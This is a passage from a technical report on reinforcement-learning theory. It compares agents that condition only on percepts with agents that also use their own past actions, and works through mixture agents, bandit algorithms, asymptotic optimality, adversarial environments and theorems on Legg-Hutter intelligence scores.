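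A programmer could easily build this by storing the result of the draw. Legg and Hutter's agents, however, are functions from histories to probabilities, with no starting moment at which to make a draw and no memory in which to store it. Alexander and colleagues show that a full-history agent can get exactly the same rewards anyway. Let π₁, …, πₙ be the members and w₁, …, wₙ their weights, which are positive and add up to 1. After a history h, the mixture agent takes action y with probability

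Σᵢ wᵢ P^πᵢ(hy) / Σᵢ wᵢ P^πᵢ(h)

Here hy is the history h followed by the action y. As before, P^π(h) is the probability that π would take the actions in h if the environment supplied the percepts in h. If the denominator is 0, no member could have reached h, and the mixture agent gives every action the same probability.

The formula is easier to interpret in another form. Since P^πᵢ(hy) equals P^πᵢ(h) · πᵢ(y | h), the probability of y is

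Σᵢ cᵢ(h) · πᵢ(y | h), where cᵢ(h) = wᵢ P^πᵢ(h) / Σⱼ wⱼ P^πⱼ(h)

This is an average of what the members would do, with weights cᵢ(h) that change as the run goes on. By Bayes' rule, cᵢ(h) is the probability that member i is playing, given the history h so far. The evidence about which member is playing comes from the agent's own past actions. The percepts affect how likely each member was to take those actions. But given the actions, the environment was equally likely to send those percepts whichever member was playing, so that probability cancels out.

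For example, suppose the members are "always heads" and "always tails", each with weight 1/2. At the first step the mixture agent chooses heads with probability 1/2. If it draws heads, the weight of "always heads" rises to 1, so the agent chooses heads at every later step. This is the agent that tosses a coin once and repeats the result.

The evidence is usually less decisive. Suppose one member chooses heads with probability 0.8 at each step and the other with probability 0.2. After one heads, the first member's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability of heads at the next step is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The chance of choosing heads twice is 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, which is also the average of the two members' chances of doing so, 0.64 and 0.04.

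The averages always match because terms cancel. The probability that the mixture agent takes a sequence of actions is a product of fractions, one for each step. A new percept does not change P^π, so each numerator equals the next denominator. The first denominator is the sum of the weights, which is 1. Everything cancels except the last numerator, Σᵢ wᵢ P^πᵢ(h), which is the weighted average of the members' probabilities. Multiplying by the environment's part of the probability and adding up the rewards gives the weighted average of the members' expected rewards.

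The set of percept-only agents, by contrast, is not closed under mixing. "Always heads" and "always tails" are both percept-only, since they ignore everything they receive. Any equal mixture of them must have an expected value of 1/2 in A and 1/2 in B, which gives a product of 1/4. A percept-only agent's product cannot exceed 1/16, so no percept-only agent is an equal mixture of the two.

Mixtures of other pairs fail too. Suppose two percept-only agents choose heads with probabilities p₁ and q₁, and p₂ and q₂, at the two steps, and that their weights are w and 1 − w. Their mixture goes heads-heads more often than independent draws with the same overall probabilities would, by

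w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂)

A negative value means less often. A percept-only agent can match the mixture in every two-step environment with blank percepts only if the value is 0, which requires the two members to have the same probability of heads in at least one step.

Averaging the members' probabilities separately at each step would produce a percept-only agent, but not a mixture. For "always heads" and "always tails", the resulting agent flips a fair coin at each step. Its expected reward is 1/4 in each environment, while the members average 1/2. Alexander and colleagues state that their mixture does not draw a new member on every turn.

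### Where the random seed goes

One can reply that a real percept-only agent could easily avoid this by drawing a random number, called a seed, when it starts and storing it. If the number is even, the agent chooses heads at both steps, and if it is odd, tails at both steps. It then expects 1/2 in both A and B without consulting its past actions.

The method works for any full-history agent. The new agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each step in advance and stores them all. If the full-history agent would choose heads with probability 0.7 at some step, the new agent chooses heads if the stored number for that step is below 0.7. The stored numbers and the percepts together determine the new agent's actions, so it can recompute its past actions as a deterministic agent does. As long as the environment has no access to the numbers, each history is as probable under the new agent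 as under the full-history agent.

The reply is correct about machines, but an agent that uses a stored seed is no longer a function of its percepts alone. The formal definitions differ in where they allow a seed, if they allow one at all.

| Formal setting | Where the seed goes | Expected rewards in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Percept-only stochastic function | Nowhere | At most 1/4 in one of them |
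| Full-history stochastic function | Nowhere, but the recorded first action does the same job | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Mixed strategy | In the draw of a plan before the game | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Program with a fixed seed | In the program | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 |
| Machine with private memory | In the memory, before the first percept | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Environment changed to send a random bit first | In the first percept | 1/2 and 1/2 |

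*Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* notes that many working agents are deterministic ones "masquerading as stochastic", because they use pseudo-random number generators, which compute random-looking numbers from a seed. Once the seed is part of the program, the agent in the example either always chooses heads or always chooses tails. The engineer who picked the seed at random can expect 1/2 in each environment, but the finished agent gets 1 in one and 0 in the other. The randomness is now in the choice of agent rather than in the agent's actions, as in a mixed strategy.

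Hutter's description of an agent as a Turing machine leaves room for a seed on the private work tape, although his function for that machine takes only percepts as input. Definitions that give an agent an internal state can include the seed in the starting state, if they allow that state to be random. Alexander and colleagues, however, rule out any outside source of this kind. Their example is an agent that acts as one member before noon and as another after noon, according to the computer's clock. A programmer could build this agent, but a function from histories to probabilities doesn't take the clock time as an input.

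Putting the seed in the first percept keeps the agent percept-only, but it changes the environment. An agent that relies on a random bit from outside doesn't receive one in the original environments A and B, where every percept before the reward is blank. The Legg-Hutter score covers environments with and without such bits.

Game theorists have similarly distinguished the rules of a game from the memory of its players. Battigalli and Generoso (2022), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, object that information sets combine what the rules tell a player with what the player remembers. In their model, players always observe the action they have just taken, and a separate description of their memory determines whether they remember it. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that a decision maker may not use an external device to record what it would otherwise forget. A percept-only stochastic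 function is stricter still, because it also excludes internal notes. In the heads-tails example, one stored bit is enough to remove the loss, and that bit holds the same information as a record of the first action.

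## What can be learned without a record of one's actions

An agent with no record of its actions can still learn in most settings that researchers study, as long as it can work out what it did. If it chooses by fresh coin tosses, it may receive the same percepts in every environment and learn nothing. It also fails to learn in an environment that calculates the agent's probabilities and sets the rewards to match them. A full-history agent can learn in both cases.

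### Two slot machines

A player chooses between two slot machines, and each win gives a reward of 1. The player wins with probability 0.4 on one machine and 0.6 on the other, but does not know which is which. Researchers call this a bandit problem and the machines its arms. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*).

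Suppose the percepts contain only the reward, and the agent picks an arm by tossing a fair coin and then forgets its pick. Its chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 in every round, whichever arm is better, so even a million wins and losses would not help it tell which one is. A full-history agent could toss the same coin, sort its wins by arm and soon find the better one.

A percept-only agent can do this too if, instead of tossing the coin, it plays arm 1 in odd rounds and arm 2 in even rounds. It needs no record of its picks, because the round number determines them. After 200 rounds it has played each arm 100 times, and the better arm has on average 20 more wins. The better arm fails to lead in only about one of every 400 such runs.

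An agent could also learn which arm is better by flipping a biased coin, though more slowly. If it plays arm 1 three times out of four, it wins 55% of the time when arm 1 is better and 45% of the time when arm 2 is better. It can tell the two cases apart by its overall win rate, but needs about four times as many rounds as the alternating agent to be equally sure. The win rate is the same in both cases only if the coin is fair.

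### When a class of environments is learnable

These agents differ in what they find out, but a definition of learning should depend on how well they end up doing. One standard measure is regret, the reward that an agent loses compared with a stated reference. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use the best policy for the environment as the reference. The regret after m steps is

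R(m) = (the highest expected total reward that any policy can reach in m steps) − (the agent's expected total reward in m steps)

A class of environments is learnable in this sense if a single agent, without being told which environment it is in, has regret that grows more slowly than m in every environment in the class. Its average regret per step, R(m)/m, then goes to zero. With the two slot machines, the best policy is to always play the better arm. The coin-tossing agent falls behind this policy by 0.1 per round, so its average regret stays at 0.1.

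The alternating agent does not quite meet the standard either, if it settles on one arm after 200 rounds. About once in 400 runs it settles on the wrong arm, and then averages 0.2 fewer wins in every later round. To bring its average regret down to zero, it has to keep testing both arms at longer and longer intervals. For example, it could test the arms in turn in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and otherwise play the arm that has won more often in those tests. In 10,000 rounds it makes 100 tests, half of them on the worse arm, so it wins about 10 fewer times. This agent is deterministic and needs no record of its actions, and its average regret goes to zero.

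Some environments punish a single mistake for ever. Imagine two doors, where one leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to no reward at all. If the doors may be either way round, no agent can have a small regret in both cases. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, use a second criterion that does not count such losses against the agent. They compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position onwards. Let V*(h) be the highest discounted future reward that any policy can expect after the history h, and let V(h) be what the agent can expect. They scale both to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is

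- strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap V*(h) − V(h) goes to zero in every environment in the class, and
- weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero in every environment in the class.

A weakly optimal agent may keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as it makes them more and more rarely. Both versions also have the odd consequence, which Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge, that an agent that has gone through the wrong door counts as optimal because no policy could do better from there.

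Leike and colleagues prove that if the expected gap goes to zero, the average regret does too, as long as the environment allows recovery from mistakes and the discounting meets some mild conditions. The converse is false. In their counterexample, one arm never gives a reward and the other always does, and the agent plays the bad arm in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It makes only 20 bad choices in the first million rounds, and its average regret goes to zero. But the gap is at least 1 minus the discount factor in every round where it plays the bad arm, so the gap does not go to zero.

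Low regret also makes an agent's actions informative to others. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) considers an observer that sees a learner's actions but not the rewards, the reverse of a percept-only agent's situation. If one arm is best and the learner's average regret goes to zero, the learner must eventually play that arm in nearly every round, so the observer can identify the best arm from the actions alone.

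### Choices that can and cannot be recomputed

Two of the best-known bandit algorithms meet the regret criterion, and they differ in how much they need a record. The first is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". In each round it gives every arm a score and plays the arm with the highest score. For rewards between 0 and 1, the version in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey has the score

(average reward from the arm so far) + √(α ln t / 2n)

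where t is the round, n is the number of times the algorithm has played the arm, and α is a constant above 2. The second term is a bonus for arms that the algorithm has seldom tried. The table shows five rounds with α = 3, where an untried arm goes first and a tie goes to arm 1.

| Round | Score of arm 1 | Score of arm 2 | Arm played | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | 1 | 1 |
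| 2 | tried once | untried | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.28 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 1.55 | 2 | |

An agent with no record of its actions can rebuild the whole table from the list of rewards, 1, 0, 0, 0, even though the scores use the number of plays and the average reward of each arm. The first play is always arm 1, so the first reward belongs to arm 1, and each later row follows from the rows above it. A percept-only agent can run UCB because the algorithm is "inherently deterministic", as *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) describes it.

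It therefore also has UCB's guarantee. In the slot machine problem, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's bound with α = 3 is 30 ln T + 3 lost wins after T rounds. For 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 280 lost wins, while the coin-tossing agent loses 1,000.

The second algorithm is Thompson sampling. The agent keeps a probability for each environment it might be in, draws one environment at random according to those probabilities, and acts as if it were in that one. In the slot machine problem, the two possible environments are "arm 1 is better" and "arm 2 is better". If the agent gives the first a probability of b, it plays arm 1 with probability b.

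With a record of its actions, the agent learns quickly. Suppose it starts with b = 0.5, plays arm 1 and wins. A win on arm 1 has probability 0.6 if arm 1 is better and 0.4 if it is not, so b rises to 0.6. Without the record, the agent has to average over the arms it might have played. The probability of a win is then

- 0.6b + 0.4(1 − b) if arm 1 is better, and
- 0.4b + 0.6(1 − b) if arm 2 is better.

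At b = 0.5, both equal 0.5, so the win leaves b unchanged and the agent tosses a fair coin forever.

A different starting belief helps only in some runs. Suppose the agent starts at b = 0.6. The update formula never takes b from above 0.5 to below it, so if arm 2 is better, the agent never comes to favour it. As b approaches 0.5, the percepts become less informative, and b can settle only at 0.5 or at 1. By the rules of probability, the agent's current belief must equal the probability-weighted average of its possible final beliefs. Since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, b settles at 1 with probability 0.2. That can happen only if arm 1 is better, which has a prior probability of 0.6, so when arm 1 is better, the agent finds out in only one run out of three. The agent reasons correctly from everything it has, but it fails because its own random choices have removed the evidence from its percepts.

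Legg and Hutter's table-keeping agents also depend on the record. Their simplest one takes the action with the best average reward in its table 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%. Suppose every entry starts at 0, ties go to arm 1, and arm 1 is the worse arm. With a record of its actions, the agent sometimes tries arm 2 at random, credits the wins to arm 2 and switches to it. In the long run it wins 59% of the time. A percept-only version cannot tell which rounds were random. If it credits every reward to the arm it favours, the entry for arm 2 stays at 0, and the agent keeps winning only 41% of the time. It could avoid this by exploring on a fixed schedule, such as every tenth round. Even the agent with a record does not learn under the regret criterion, because it never reduces its exploration and so keeps losing 0.01 per round.

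In some environments, an agent can infer its past actions from its rewards. In Legg and Hutter's alternation example, the agent earns a reward whenever its last two actions differ, so each reward shows whether it switched. A percept-only agent that always starts with "up" can therefore work out every later action, including the random ones. A version of the agent whose table includes the last two actions could learn to alternate without being given a record of its actions.

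Losing the record only some of the time is also much less harmful. In *Learning for Bandits under Action Erasures* (2024), a learner sends its choice of arm over an unreliable channel. A share ε of the messages is lost at random, and another arm may then be played. The learner knows which arm it requested but not whether that arm was played. With K arms, the unavoidable extra regret is of order K/(1 − ε). It does not grow with the number of rounds, so the learner's average regret can still go to zero.

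### The action's place in the belief update

The slot machines have no memory, but in many environments an action also changes what happens later. Leike and colleagues cover these cases with one formula, including environments that the agent can only partly observe. They start with a weight w(μ) for each environment μ in a countable class, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list. After the history x₁a₁x₂a₂…xₖ, the weight of μ is proportional to

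w(μ) · μ(x₁) · μ(x₂ | x₁a₁) · … · μ(xₖ | x₁a₁…xₖ₋₁aₖ₋₁)

(Leike and colleagues let the agent move first, so their indices differ slightly.) Each factor is the probability of a percept given everything before it, including the agent's actions. The probabilities with which the agent chose those actions do not appear because they are the same for every μ and cancel.

For a stochastic percept-only agent, the action probabilities no longer cancel. The agent has to sum this product over every action sequence it might have taken, weighted by its probability of taking that sequence. The sum still gives the correct belief for an agent that has only the percepts, but different environments can produce the same sum. In the example with the fair coin and the slot machines, the sum is always the same for the different environments.

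The same thing happens to beliefs about a hidden state within a known environment. Suppose an agent controls a valve that it cannot see, and a sensor reports whether the valve is open and is right 80% of the time. Turning the valve closes it if it is open and opens it if it is closed. The agent is 90% sure that the valve is open. It tosses a fair coin to decide whether to turn the valve, and the sensor then reports "open".

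| What the agent has on record | Belief in "open" before the report | Belief in "open" after the report |
|---|---|---|
| It left the valve alone | 90% | 97% |
| It turned the valve | 10% | 31% |
| Neither | 50% | 80% |

In the last row, the agent would have been at 50% before the report whatever it had believed earlier, because forgetting one coin toss loses all the information from previous sensor reports. If the agent had turned the valve according to a fixed rule, it could have recomputed its action and used the first or second row.

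### Fixing the coin tosses in advance

So an agent can learn without a record of its actions if it avoids unrecorded randomness. For a large family of criteria, a deterministic agent can learn any environment that a randomising agent can, because a suitable fixed sequence of coin tosses works as well as fresh ones.

The argument requires a countable class of environments. The class of all computable environments qualifies, because each has a program and programs can be listed. The argument also requires a success criterion determined by the record of a single run, such as the share of rounds spent on the worse arm going to zero. The argument applies to any stochastic full-history agent that succeeds with probability 1 in every environment in the class.

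1. Let the agent draw all its random numbers before the run starts, like the agent with a stored seed. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) writes every bandit strategy in this form, as a fixed rule together with a sequence of independent random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Call a sequence bad for an environment if the agent, using that sequence, has a chance of failing there. The probability of drawing a bad sequence must be zero, or the agent would sometimes fail in that environment.
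3. The class gives a numbered list of sets of bad sequences, each with probability zero. Together they still have probability zero, so almost every sequence is good for all the environments at once.
4. Fix one of these good sequences and build it into the agent. The agent is now deterministic and succeeds in every environment in the class. Like any deterministic agent, it has a percept-only counterpart that acts identically.

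By this standard, a percept-only agent can learn everything a full-history agent can. The third step would fail for an uncountable class, which could contain a hostile environment for every possible sequence. The argument also requires success with probability 1, so it does not cover the heads-tails example, where no agent can get the reward with probability 1 in both environments.

Lattimore and Hutter propose a similar substitution for their own agent, which goes through a list of deterministic environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step n, the agent also has a probability of 1/n of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log n steps. With a constant discount factor, it is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in every deterministic computable environment. They remark that the agent's random choices could be replaced by fixed Martin-Löf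 random sequences, which pass every computable test for randomness. They warn that their proof is delicate and may not extend to environments that behave randomly.

The counting argument extends to such environments because it needs only some good sequence, not every Martin-Löf random sequence to be good. With a constant discount factor, weak asymptotic optimality also carries over, although it is not strictly a run-by-run criterion, since V(h) depends on what the agent would do next. Fixing the tosses raises the gap at some steps and lowers it at others, and these differences average out over a long run.

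The argument gives no way to find a good sequence, and a computer may be unable to produce one. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no computable deterministic agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. For any such agent, they describe an environment that runs the agent's program and gives a reward of 1 only for actions that differ from the program's output. The agent never earns a reward there, while the best policy earns 1 at every step. So if the rest of the agent is computable, a good sequence of fixed tosses cannot be. For example, a pseudo-random number generator with a fixed seed would fail in the environment that runs the same generator.

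Lattimore and Hutter's agent would be uncomputable even if it were given the tosses, because no program can always find the first environment that fits the history. They point out that a program can do this for smaller classes that it can list, such as environments with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rational rewards. The hostile environment may lie outside such a class, and a computable sequence of tosses could then be good enough.

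### Where fresh randomness is needed

Fixed tosses do not work for strong asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with an environment in which "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each run would lower its expected future reward by a fixed amount. A second environment is identical until some time after the agent has stopped, when a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". With a discount factor of 0.95, six in a row are enough. A deterministic agent that no longer makes such runs never finds this reward, so its expected future reward stays at 1/2 when it could be at least 3/4.

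A stochastic agent can avoid this trap. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. This probability goes to zero, so the expected loss from exploring at each step does too, yet the agent never stops exploring. It explores about 14 times in the first million steps. If its random draws are fixed in advance, so are the steps at which it explores. Just before each of those steps, its expected future reward drops by the full amount lost by exploring, and the size of this drop does not go to zero over time.

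Leike and colleagues did not know whether any agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues showed that one can be, if it looks only a limited distance ahead. Their agent, Inq, plans exploratory "expeditions" of every length and is more likely to follow one the more it expects to learn from it. It decides at random at each step whether to follow an expedition, so it completes a ten-step expedition only if it decides to follow it ten times.

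Thompson sampling meets a slightly weaker version of the criterion, in which the gap goes to zero on average over runs. No deterministic agent can meet that version in all computable environments either. In a deterministic environment, such an agent has only one possible run, so the average gap is the gap itself.

Both agents use their past actions throughout. Inq updates its beliefs on the whole history, and its next exploratory action depends on what has happened since the expedition began. These results show that deterministic agents cannot do everything stochastic ones can. But a percept-only agent may also randomise, and neither paper settles whether such an agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal.

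### An environment that balances the rewards

Randomness also matters when the environment works against the agent. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner, usually called the adversary, sets the payout of every machine in every round. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) defines an adaptive adversary as one that may base its next payouts on everything that has happened so far. It must still set them before the agent randomly chooses its next machine.

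An adversary that knows a deterministic agent's program can keep the agent's total reward at 0, whether or not the agent has a record of its actions. In each round, the adversary sets the reward to 0 for the arm the agent is about to play and 1 for the other. Over T rounds, one of the two arms would have given a total reward of at least T/2 if played every time. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) therefore uses only randomised learners against such adversaries.

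A stochastic percept-only agent loses too, because the adversary can remove all the information from its percepts. Let q be the probability that the agent plays arm 1 in the current round. For a percept-only agent, q depends only on past percepts, so an adversary that knows the program and sees the percepts can calculate it. The adversary then uses one of two rules throughout the run:

- In world A, arm 1 wins with probability 1 − q/2 and arm 2 with probability (1 − q)/2.
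- In world B, arm 1 wins with probability q/2 and arm 2 with probability (1 + q)/2.

Arm 1 is better by 1/2 in world A, and arm 2 is better by 1/2 in world B. The agent's chance of winning is

- in A: q(1 − q/2) + (1 − q)(1 − q)/2 = 1/2
- in B: q · q/2 + (1 − q)(1 + q)/2 = 1/2

Whatever the agent does, its wins and losses look like tosses of a fair coin in both worlds. Its percepts therefore have the same probabilities in both, and q changes in the same way. In each round the agent falls behind the better arm by (1 − q)/2 in A and by q/2 in B.

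| q | Arms 1 and 2 in world A | Arms 1 and 2 in world B | Regret per round in A | Regret per round in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent's expected regrets in the two worlds always add up to 1/2 per round, so its average regret cannot go to zero in both. After T rounds, the two regrets add up to T/2, so the agent's expected regret is at least T/4 in one of the worlds. Which world that is can change as T grows, because q can change.

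*Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Bandit Feedback*, by Agarwal, Dekel and Xiao, contains a similar argument. In each round, the player chooses a point x between 0 and 1. The adversary sees x and then assigns a loss to every point z. This loss is either z − x in every round or x − z in every round. The player's own loss is always 0, so it cannot tell which adversary it faces, and its regret against one of them is at least T/4. If x = q, arm 1 is z = 1 and arm 2 is z = 0, then halving these losses and subtracting the results from 1/2 gives the winning probabilities in worlds A and B. This report, not the paper, interprets x as the probability of arm 1 and so applies the argument to percept-only agents.

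Agarwal and colleagues use the example to show that an adversary who sees the player's current move is too powerful for bandit problems. They then allow only adversaries that respond to past moves. This restriction does not help a percept-only agent, because the adversary needs only q, which it can calculate from past percepts without seeing the current draw.

A full-history agent can do much better against the same adversary. In world A, it wins more often on arm 1 than on arm 2, and it can notice this because it has a record of which arm it played. Exp3, the standard algorithm for such problems, estimates the total loss of each arm, counting a failure to win as a loss of 1, and plays arms with lower totals more often. It divides each loss by the probability with which it chose that arm. If it plays arm 1 with probability 0.2 and loses, it adds 1/0.2 = 5 to the total for arm 1 and nothing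 to the total for arm 2. This makes up for the four rounds in five in which it does not play arm 1, so the estimates are right on average. Without a record of which arm it played, Exp3 could not determine which total to change.

*Online Learning* (2018) gives an upper bound of order √(TK ln K) on Exp3's regret over T rounds with K arms. With the best known constant, the bound for two arms is about 170 after 10,000 rounds, while a percept-only agent loses at least 2,500 in one of the worlds. After a million rounds, the figures are about 1,700 and 250,000. These bounds apply to regret averaged over the agent's random draws. The variant Exp3-IX, from *Explore no more* (2015), also keeps regret low with high probability in a single run.

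A percept-only agent with a stored seed could still learn if the adversary did not know the seed, because it could recompute its draws and run Exp3. If the adversary does know the seed, it can predict every action, and the agent is in the same position as a deterministic one. This is consistent with the argument for fixed tosses, where the tosses are chosen for a given class of environments, because here the adversary is chosen after the tosses are fixed.

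The T/4 bound depends on how one measures regret against an environment that reacts to the agent. The calculation compares the agent with a single arm under the payouts that the adversary actually set. But if the agent had played arm 1 every time, it would have received different percepts, which would have changed q and therefore the payouts. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the meaning of regret ambiguous in such cases. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose comparing the agent with what the other choices would have earned once the adversary had reacted to them, a measure they call policy regret. It matches the definition that Leike and colleagues use for general environments, which evaluates the reference policy on its own run.

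Under policy regret, the proof of the T/4 bound no longer covers every percept-only agent. Full-history agents also lose their general guarantee. Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can keep its policy regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary with unlimited memory, although this is possible if the adversary responds only to a limited number of recent moves. An agent that tosses a fair coin in every round loses T/4 in both worlds under either measure, because its q is always 1/2 and the arms therefore win with fixed probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. With these fixed probabilities, Exp3 and UCB would both find the better arm, and UCB would need only the rewards to do it.

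## Whether intelligence scores change

Agents can reach the same Legg-Hutter scores, including the same maximum, whether their actions depend on the full history or only on percepts. The two kinds of agent differ in how they can spread their rewards across environments. A stochastic full-history agent may therefore have no exact percept-only substitute, and the closest one may score higher or lower.

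### The attainable scores

A deterministic full-history agent has the same score as its percept-only counterpart, because the two act identically in every environment.

A stochastic agent's score is an average of deterministic agents' scores. Suppose the agent draws all its random numbers before the run. Each possible sequence of numbers turns it into a deterministic agent, and the stochastic agent's expected reward in any environment is the average of these deterministic agents' expected rewards. The Legg-Hutter score is a weighted sum of expected rewards, so it averages in the same way. An average cannot exceed every value in it, so at least one of the deterministic agents scores at least as high as the stochastic one. That deterministic agent has a percept-only counterpart with the same score.

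The heads-tails example shows this on a small scale. Environment A gives a reward of 1 for heads twice, and B gives a reward of 1 for tails twice. Suppose A has weight 0.6, B has weight 0.4, and all other environments have weight 0.

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Always heads | 0.6 |
| Always tails | 0.4 |
| Heads then tails, or tails then heads | 0 |
| Tosses a coin once and repeats the result | (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5 |
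| Tosses a fair coin at each step | (0.6 + 0.4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25 |

Both coin-tossing agents score less than "always heads", which needs neither a coin nor a record.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a setting where later rewards count for less, so some agent always reaches the highest score. Without discounting, there may be no best agent. For example, an environment could give a reward of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ to an agent that stops after k steps, so waiting one more step always earns slightly more. In that case, the upper limit on scores is still the same for both kinds of agent, by the averaging argument.

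Whether agents can score between the lowest and highest values depends on whether they may randomise. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to no reward. If this environment has 99.9% of the total weight, no deterministic agent, the only kind they consider, scores between 0.001 and 0.999. An agent that chooses its first action by flipping a fair coin scores about 0.5, without needing a record of its actions.

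Percept-only agents can fill every such gap. If one percept-only agent scores lower than another, we can change its answers to the other agent's, one list of percepts at a time, starting with the shortest lists. As each answer shifts gradually from the old probabilities to the new ones, the score changes linearly, so it never jumps. Because rewards are never negative, copying enough of the early answers gives the first agent at least nearly all of the second agent's score. The score must therefore pass through every value in between.

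### The score of a particular agent

Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent's second choice matches its first, and sends only blank percepts before that. An agent that tosses a coin once and repeats the result always gets the reward. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at each step, its two choices match half the time, so the expected reward falls from 1 to 1/2. If the environment rewards the agent only for ten matching choices in a row, the expected reward falls from 1 to 1/512.

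Not all percept-only agents suffer this loss, since "always heads" also earns 1. In an environment that rewards two different choices, the agent with independent tosses does better, earning 1/2 while the agent that repeats its toss earns nothing. If the matching and mismatching environments have equal weight, the gain and the loss cancel. The total change in score depends on the weights of all the environments where the two agents earn different rewards.

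### Which theorems about mixtures survive

Alexander and colleagues use mixture agents to prove several theorems about any intelligence score that is a weighted sum of expected rewards with nonnegative weights. Their agents are full-history agents, so each theorem must be checked separately for percept-only agents.

The basic theorem shows that a mixture agent earns the weighted average of its members' rewards in every environment, so its score is the weighted average of their scores. For percept-only agents, only a weaker form of the result about scores holds. If rewards are non-negative, some percept-only agent always has the average score, because percept-only agents reach every score between those of the members. But that agent may earn more than the average in some environments and less in others. The construction was meant to combine agents without side effects, which requires the average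 in every environment.

#### Swapping rewards and punishments

The next theorem allows negative rewards, or punishments. The dual of an agent acts as the agent would if every reward in its history had the opposite sign. For example, the reverser switches direction whenever the reward falls, so its dual switches whenever the reward rises. An agent is self-dual if swapping the signs doesn't change its actions. Every agent that ignores rewards is self-dual.

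Alexander and colleagues compare two conditions on a score:

- A score is weakly symmetric if every self-dual agent scores 0.
- A score is strongly symmetric if an agent and its dual always have opposite scores, such as 0.3 and −0.3.

A strongly symmetric score is also weakly symmetric, because a self-dual agent's score must equal its own negative and so must be 0. To prove the converse, Alexander and colleagues mix an agent and its dual in equal parts. The mixture is self-dual, so its score is 0 if the scoring is weakly symmetric. The mixture's score is also the average of the agent's score and its dual's, so those two scores must be negatives of each other.

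This proof fails for percept-only agents because the mixture usually needs a record of its past actions. The theorem is still true for them, though, by a different argument that is not in the paper. Take a percept-only agent and its dual, and build two new agents from them:

- The first new agent acts as the original if the first nonzero reward is positive, and as the dual if it is negative.
- The second new agent does the opposite.

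Until a nonzero reward arrives, the original and its dual act alike, and both new agents act the same way. If the first nonzero reward is positive, the first new agent then behaves as the original and the second as the dual, and if it is negative, they trade roles. Both new agents are percept-only, since the percepts include the sign of that reward, and both are self-dual. In every environment, their expected rewards add up to the same total as those of the original and its dual. Under a weakly symmetric score, both new agents score 0, so the original and its dual must have opposite scores.

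The same construction works for deterministic agents, which are not closed under mixing either.

Switching between the two definitions also doesn't change whether agents and their duals have opposite scores, as long as the expected total reward stays between −1 and 1 at every step. If percept-only agents and their duals have opposite scores, so do all deterministic full-history agents and their duals, because each has a percept-only counterpart. Averaging over random numbers extends this to stochastic full-history agents.

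Symmetry also removes the difference between the two coin-tossing agents. Both ignore rewards, so both get 0 under any symmetric score. The agent that repeats its toss loses as much where matching is punished as it gains where matching is rewarded.

#### Telling sets of agents apart

Alexander and colleagues also ask which sets of agents an environment can single out. They call a set separable if, in some environment, its members all do better than every other agent or all do worse. A set is discernable if, in some environment, no member earns the same expected reward as a non-member. They prove that a set is separable exactly when it is discernable and both the set and its complement are closed under mixtures.

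The choice of definition changes which sets of agents are separable. One example is the set of agents that are certain to choose heads twice or certain to choose tails twice. The matching environment separates this set among percept-only agents, because the set's members earn 1 and any other percept-only agent has some chance of a mismatch and earns less. No environment can separate it among full-history agents. The agent that tosses a coin once and repeats the result is outside the set, but it is an equal mixture of two members, so its expected reward always lies between theirs.

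One half of the theorem still holds for percept-only agents if "closed under mixtures" covers only percept-only mixtures. If a set is separable, the members' rewards and the non-members' rewards lie in two non-overlapping intervals. A percept-only mixture of members earns an average of their rewards, so it is also a member, and the same goes for non-members. The proof of the other half constructs mixtures with particular expected rewards, which may not be percept-only. Whether that half holds for percept-only agents remains open.

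#### Local maxima

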